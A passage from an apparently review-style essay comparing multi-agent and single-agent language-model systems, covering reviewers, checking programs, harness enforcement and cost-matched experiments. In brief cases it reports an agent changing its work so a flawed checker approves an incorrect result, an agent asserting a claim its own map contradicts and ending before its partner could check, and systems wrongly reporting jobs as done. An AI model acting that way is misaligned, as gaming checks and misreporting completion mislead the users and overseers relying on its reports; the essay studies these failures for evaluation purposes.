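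Heng's proof that messages can't supply a missing fact also applies to panels of reviewers. He tested it on GPT-6 Sol with 40 tasks in which the model had to name the current version of a setting. He hid the last event in the log, which left three equally possible answers. A planner with a verifier got 13 right, and a majority vote over five attempts got 13 of 39, both about as good as guessing. When he added one sentence stating the missing fact, the model got all 40 right.

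### Reviewing by running something

Running the result is one way to get evidence that the worker didn't provide. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a reviewer that turns claims about a finished run into procedures, carries them out and keeps the evidence. On 445 recorded runs of command-line tasks, it judged more accurately than the best score-only reviewer in the comparison. In one case, the official grader had accepted a program that broke a condition printed in the task, and the reviewer kept an executable counterexample.

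Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProofBench*, compared fresh judgements by a model with reusable checking programs that the same model had written. The 97 tasks involved four web services, including an issue tracker and a file store. Both kinds of reviewer could inspect the data before and after the agent's work. These results are for DeepSeek Flash:

| | Checking program | Fresh judgement |
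|---|---|---|
| Faulty results accepted, tasks involving collections | 3.5% | 31.7% |
| Good results accepted, same tasks | 77.8% | 98.6% |
| Balanced accuracy on ordinary agent results | 92.1% | 99.0% |
| Median time per check | 0.58 seconds | 20.69 seconds |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good results accepted and the share of bad results rejected. If 60 of 100 results had faults like those in the first row, about 6% of the results the programs approved would be bad, compared with about a third of those the model approved. But the programs would also reject nine of the 40 good results, and the model did better than the programs on the ordinary results.

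A reusable program can also make mistakes if it stores a value that changes between runs. In one task, the agent had to assign a garden plot to somebody and keep the plot's initial status. The status was "Active" when the model wrote the programs, and one of them stored that word. When the same task later began with a "Dormant" plot, the program rejected the correct result and accepted one that had changed the plot to "Active".

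Such mistakes affected the agents' results. Ning and colleagues used each of 44 programs to decide when an agent could stop, running it from two saved points. Of the 33 programs that had judged every test case correctly on the new data, 32 led to correct results both times, compared with only one of the 11 that had made a mistake. Developers should therefore test a checking program on data like the data it will be used on, including some results already known to be right or wrong.

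A simpler method, telling the agent twice to finish the request and preserve completed work, did at least as well as using a reviewer. From the 44 points saved partway through a task, it produced 42 correct results, compared with 41 for fresh judgements and 33 for checking programs. The agents learned only that the reviewer had rejected their work, not why. In one case, a program rejected a correct assignment of issues to a team. The agent then moved two of the issues to the old team, and the program approved the incorrect result. Keeping tests hidden from a worker prevents it from writing code just to pass them, but the worker still needs to be told which requirement it failed.

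### Stronger reviewers and faulty tests

A stronger model can judge results very well when it has the relevant data. Ning and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to review 195 results from their benchmark without seeing the official verdicts. It found three impossible to settle and agreed with the official verdict on 191 of the other 192. Astra did much better than TeamBench's small Verifiers, but it also had business records from before and after the work, and the tasks were different.

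The same model was less dependable at writing checks. In *VerifierBench* (2026), Astra wrote 222 checking programs per batch, and 68 to 75 of them rejected every result they were given, good or bad. These programs caused about 94% of all false rejections. A developer can catch most such failures by running each new program on one result known to be good.

Tests written by an independent reviewer are easier to dispute than a bare opinion. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a reviewing system wrote executable tests of an agent's software, and only 0.7% to 2.3% of the tests were wrong. Most of the wrong ones demanded behaviour that the specification left open. The harness that ran the tests caused more errors than the reviewer did, because it silently failed every test designed to run with several inputs. The researchers discovered this only when the agent that built the software rejected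 the supposed counterexamples.

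## Would a stronger model or a single agent avoid the problem?

A stronger model can avoid a completion failure if it can find the fact it lacks, and a single agent can avoid one if the whole job fits in its context. Both still fail in some cases, and preventing some of those failures requires a program outside the agents to track a limit or a change.

### Three answers

Developers could wait for stronger models instead of building anything new. A message between workers and some simple addition would have exposed two of the business trip's three faults. A model that detected such gaps would write better briefs, check doubtful reports and review merged work more carefully.

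Another answer is to use fewer agents. When one agent does the whole job, it has already seen the flight when it chooses the hotel. It also doesn't rely on a brief that might leave out the budget or a worker's report that might be false.

Heng argues that the harness must track what no agent can see. In his scheme, models propose actions, while the harness holds the shared state and decides which actions take effect. He doesn't think an orchestrator can do this, because it is another model with its own limited context.

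### What a stronger model can find out

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better base models alone will not remove the failures in their taxonomy. Their data give this some support, since ChatDev and MetaGPT failed at very different rates when both ran on GPT-4o. This difference shows that design matters, but a much better model might still have reduced the failures of both.

Heng's hidden-fact experiment is a more direct test. When GPT-6 Sol could see the complete log of changes to a setting, it named the current version correctly in all 40 tasks. When the last event was hidden, it got 12 to 17 right, whether Heng tried more reasoning, reviewer roles or majority votes. Guessing among the three possible answers would get about 13 right on average, and 17 or more roughly one time in seven.

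The low scores follow from the design, since all three answers fitted the evidence equally well. The perfect score with the complete log is more informative because it shows that the model could do the task once it had the missing fact.

However, the agents in the experiment had no way to look for the missing event, so the result doesn't show that stronger models can't help. Heng's proof covers agents that reason and exchange messages without making any new observation. It no longer applies once an agent reads the setting's live value, because that is a new observation. A stronger model may be more likely to suspect that a log is incomplete and check. If it can't check, it can at least say that the answer is uncertain, which makes the failure open. Nobody has yet measured how much more often stronger models check or say they are uncertain.

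Stronger models do help when the agents together have all the facts. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 32 kinds of puzzle, such as finding a route through a maze, with part of the information in each agent's context. They compared each pair with a single agent of the same model that had the whole puzzle. Across 11 models, the pairs scored about 28% lower than the single agents. The weakest models lost roughly half of the single agent's score, and the strongest lost the least. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs on puzzles about satisfying a set of constraints.

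A careful reader could have caught some of the mistakes. In one maze, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro drew a combined map that showed a wall in a square on the route it was about to propose. Just below the map, it wrote that the square was open, and it ended the conversation before its partner could check. Sun and colleagues recovered about 38% of the loss by adding instructions to give a source for every claim, ask the partner a specific question, write out the combined information before answering, and have the other agent redo the reasoning. Since changing the prompt fixes part of the problem, a stronger model might fix more.

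### The same coding agents with and without workers

The best evidence on using fewer agents comes from Li and colleagues' paired runs, which kept the model, prompt and time limit the same. The table shows the share of tasks the model fully solved alone and with workers available.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 71.0% / 71.0% | 83.0% / 59.0% | 77.0% / 59.0% |
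| RepoZero | 150 | 40.0% / 40.7% | 42.7% / 26.7% | 37.3% / 38.7% |
| NL2Repo | 26 | 34.6% / 57.7% | 57.7% / 65.4% | 57.7% / 46.2% |
| LoopsBench | 28 | 21.4% / 25.0% | 7.1% / 21.4% | 25.0% / 25.0% |
| ProgramBench | 50 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Across all the tasks, Claude Code solved 164 alone and 122 with workers, and Kimi Code's total fell from 155 alone to 136 with workers. Both drops are statistically significant. Codex's total rose from 146 to 154, which could be chance.

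Each SWE-bench Verified task is to fix one issue in an existing project, so there is little to divide among workers. Claude Code solved 29 of these tasks only when it worked alone and 5 only when it used workers. On LoopsBench, it solved 2 of 28 tasks alone and 6 with workers. The four additional solved tasks are encouraging, but if workers made no difference, four changed results would still all go in the same direction one time in eight.

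Codex solved 71 SWE-bench tasks with workers and 71 without, including nine in each arrangement that it failed in the other. Li and colleagues take such differences as a sign that workers extend what an agent can do. But each arrangement had only one run per task, and two solo runs might differ just as much.

Workers helped more on benchmarks that required larger programs. Averaged over the three agents, the share of tests passed with workers fell by 8.3 points on RepoZero, hardly changed on NL2Repo, and rose by 1.2 points on ProgramBench and 4.3 on LoopsBench. Four benchmarks are weak evidence of a trend, and they differ in more than program size. In some runs, a worker found what a solo agent missed. In a LoopsBench security task that Codex failed when working alone, a Codex worker identified a mathematical requirement for recovering a secret key, the orchestrator corrected its code accordingly,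 and the program passed every check.

Runs with workers used between 1.41 times (Claude Code) and 3.31 times (Codex) as many tokens as single-agent runs, and they took longer on average in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark. Codex used 24.12 million tokens per solved task with workers and 7.69 million alone, or more than 300 million extra tokens for each of the eight additional tasks it solved. Claude Code might have lost fewer tasks with a later deadline, since uneven workloads, mostly from creating too many workers for the time available, made up 39.8% of its labelled failures.

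### Where a single agent struggles

In TeamBench, Kim and colleagues compared a full team of agents with a single agent on 155 tasks, using Gemini-3 Flash. The team scored only 0.5 points out of 100 higher, a difference that could be chance. They then sorted the tasks by difficulty into five equal groups, based on the single agent's score. The team did 15.7 points better in the hardest group and 8.8 better in the next, but 6.8 to 10.1 points worse in the other three. They attribute the gains to planning and the losses to the Verifier.

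Some of this pattern would appear even if teams and single agents were equally good. A single agent's score on a task depends partly on luck, so a second attempt, whether by a team or a single agent, tends to score higher after an unlucky run and lower after a lucky one. Sorting the tasks by one set of solo runs and comparing the team with a separate set would remove this effect.

The figures by model also suggest that agents that do well alone gain little from teamwork. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 37.8% of 90 tasks as a team and 35.6% alone, a difference of two tasks. Most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's apparent 20-point gain from teamwork reflects its unusually poor solo result with the full specification, since a single Sonnet agent without the full specification passed at least as many tasks as the team.

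### Work with few links between its parts

Yuan and colleagues propose a test of whether a task divides well, based on how its steps depend on each other. Difficulty alone doesn't determine this. They draw each step of a run as a point, with an arrow to every later step that would go noticeably worse without it. An arrow is a bridge if removing it would split the drawing into two pieces. A bridge is a good place for a handoff, because everything the second piece needs from the first passes along that one arrow.

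If we treat each booking as one step, the business trip has no bridges. The flight's price limits what is left for the hotel and the room, and the hotel's price limits what is left for the room, so the three bookings form a loop. Giving each booking a fixed quota removes these budget links. The landing time still links the flight to the hotel, but that link is now a bridge, and the flight worker can pass that time on to the hotel worker.

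Yuan and colleagues tested a system called SAIGE, which creates a worker only where it expects a bridge and lets agents fetch earlier results when they need them. The scores below are for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with at most four agents:

| Type of task | Single agent | Three existing multi-agent methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work | 76.7 | 67.5–71.5 | 75.5 |
| Whole software repositories | 48.7 | 41.0–47.4 | 49.2 |
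| Research reports | 51.5 | 48.4–54.4 | 55.2 |
| Everyday assistant tasks | 53.6 | 52.7–65.9 | 71.8 |

The everyday tasks come closest to a comparison at equal cost. SAIGE scored 18 points higher than the single agent on them, using 185 million input tokens and 3 million output tokens against the single agent's 189 million and 2 million. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it scored 12 points higher at a similar cost. When the limit rose from four agents to six, SAIGE's score on everyday tasks with DeepSeek fell from 71.8 to 64.0, and its token use nearly doubled.

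The evidence that bridges explain these results is weaker than the evidence for the results. Yuan and colleagues examined the dependencies after the runs and reported a bridge count only for the everyday tasks, which averaged 2.82 bridges. They also found that existing multi-agent methods did worse than a single agent on NL2Repo, where Li and colleagues found that Codex and Claude Code did better with workers. The methods and models differed, and Li and colleagues sampled only 26 of the tasks, so whether repository work divides well may depend on which system divides it.

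### One agent with all the facts

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the difficulty lies in combining information or in exchanging it. When they gave one agent both partial views of a puzzle, still in their separate forms, it kept 93% to 99% of its score on the complete puzzle. Most of the loss therefore came from having two agents communicate. Working with a weaker partner also lowered GPT-5's score, from 0.93 alone to between 0.71 and 0.76 when it shared the puzzles with the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano. These results strongly favour a single agent, but only for small puzzles that Sun and colleagues chose because one agent could solve them. Longer work is harder for a single agent, as the falling success rates in SkillHorizon show.

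A single agent can also break a rule even when it has all the information. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had agents divide up to ten tasks among three team members without exceeding the members' private and shared resources. In one arrangement, a single agent had all the information and decided in one round. In another, team members each had part of the information and could talk for up to six rounds. In a third, every team member had all the information. The scores are percentages of the best possible result, and an allocation that exceeds a resource limit scores zero.

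| Model | One agent, all information | Team, divided information | Team, all information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 91.7 | 80.3 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 53.5 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 58.5 | 60.1 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40.5 | 49.7 | 55.0 |

For the two stronger models, dividing the information hurt more than discussion helped. GLM-4.7 did about equally well alone and as a team. GPT-4.1-mini did better as a team, and the advantage was clearer when the agents also had a solver and a program that checks whether an allocation stays within the limits. Even with those tools and every fact, a single GPT-4.1-mini agent failed to produce a valid allocation on 31 of 60 tasks, compared with 12 for the team with divided information.

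After reading such cases, Wang and colleagues concluded that discussion gave the agents a chance to reflect and correct errors. But the single agent had only one round, so the comparison doesn't show that correction requires a second agent. A single agent told to recheck its allocation several times might have caught the same violations.

### What the harness has to hold

The case for the harness is strongest when several agents share a limit or a record that a program can track. Enforcing the command limit kept Heng's teams within it, while showing them a count mostly had not. A more capable model might respect a visible count more often, but it still couldn't account for a command that another agent issued at the same moment.

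Heng's theorem also applies to the harness, which can guarantee only what its own records distinguish, so somebody has to decide which facts it keeps. Finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Heng instead looks for two situations that appear the same in the records but require different actions, adds a fact that tells them apart, and repeats. In his test, this produced a sufficient context at 28% of the cost of sharing every field. If no available fact separates the two situations, the harness raises an alert instead of approving the action.

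Developers don't need Heng's framework for this. An ordinary ledger, quota or version check worked as well as his harness when it already held the relevant state.

In the business trip example, a harness could enforce the cap, but it couldn't check the landing time against the desk hours until somebody recorded that requirement. Recognising the requirement takes a person or a capable model, so better models would also make the harness more useful.

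### A comparison at equal cost

None of these studies gives a single agent the same budget as a team and lets the agent use it freely. Li and colleagues fixed the time limit but not the number of tokens, and Yuan and colleagues reported token use without fixing it. Sun and colleagues let their single agent revise its answer once, while pairs could exchange up to 50 rounds of messages.

Extra computation could account for much of the gain from adding workers. On NL2Repo, Codex solved 34.6% of the tasks alone and 57.7% with workers, but used 2.8 times as many tokens with workers. If two solo attempts each had an independent 34.6% chance of success, at least one would succeed 57% of the time, and together they would use fewer tokens than the run with workers. That estimate is optimistic, because an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again, and something has to pick out the successful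 attempt.

On 28 TeamBench tasks, Kim and colleagues tried two stronger single-agent set-ups, one with step-by-step reasoning and one with a second pass. Neither did as well as the team. Missing sign-off files may explain part of the difference, since they accounted for most of the team's lead in Heng's reanalysis.

A better experiment would give every arrangement the same amount of money per task:

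| Arrangement | How it could spend the budget |
|---|---|
| One agent | Rechecking its work or starting again |
| One agent on a stronger, more expensive model | Fewer tokens, with less room to recheck |
| Orchestrator and workers | Dividing the task, handoffs and a final check |
| Each of the above, with enforced global constraints | As above, minus the cost of running the enforcement |

The tasks should range from separate searches to work in which every part depends on every other, and some should be too large for one context. Researchers should run each arrangement several times per task, because results vary so much between runs. They should count both the successes and the runs in which the system wrongly told the user the job was done. They should also measure time separately, since some users will pay more for a faster answer. Li and colleagues found 366 cases in which an agent solved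 a task both with and without workers, and workers cut the time by at least a fifth in 46 of them.

If the single agent matched the team on separable tasks at equal cost, workers would be worth using mainly for speed or for jobs too large for one context window. If the team still did better, as SAIGE did on everyday tasks, dividing the work would provide a benefit that extra attempts can't. The runs with enforced constraints would show how many of the remaining failures involved a rule that a program could have enforced.
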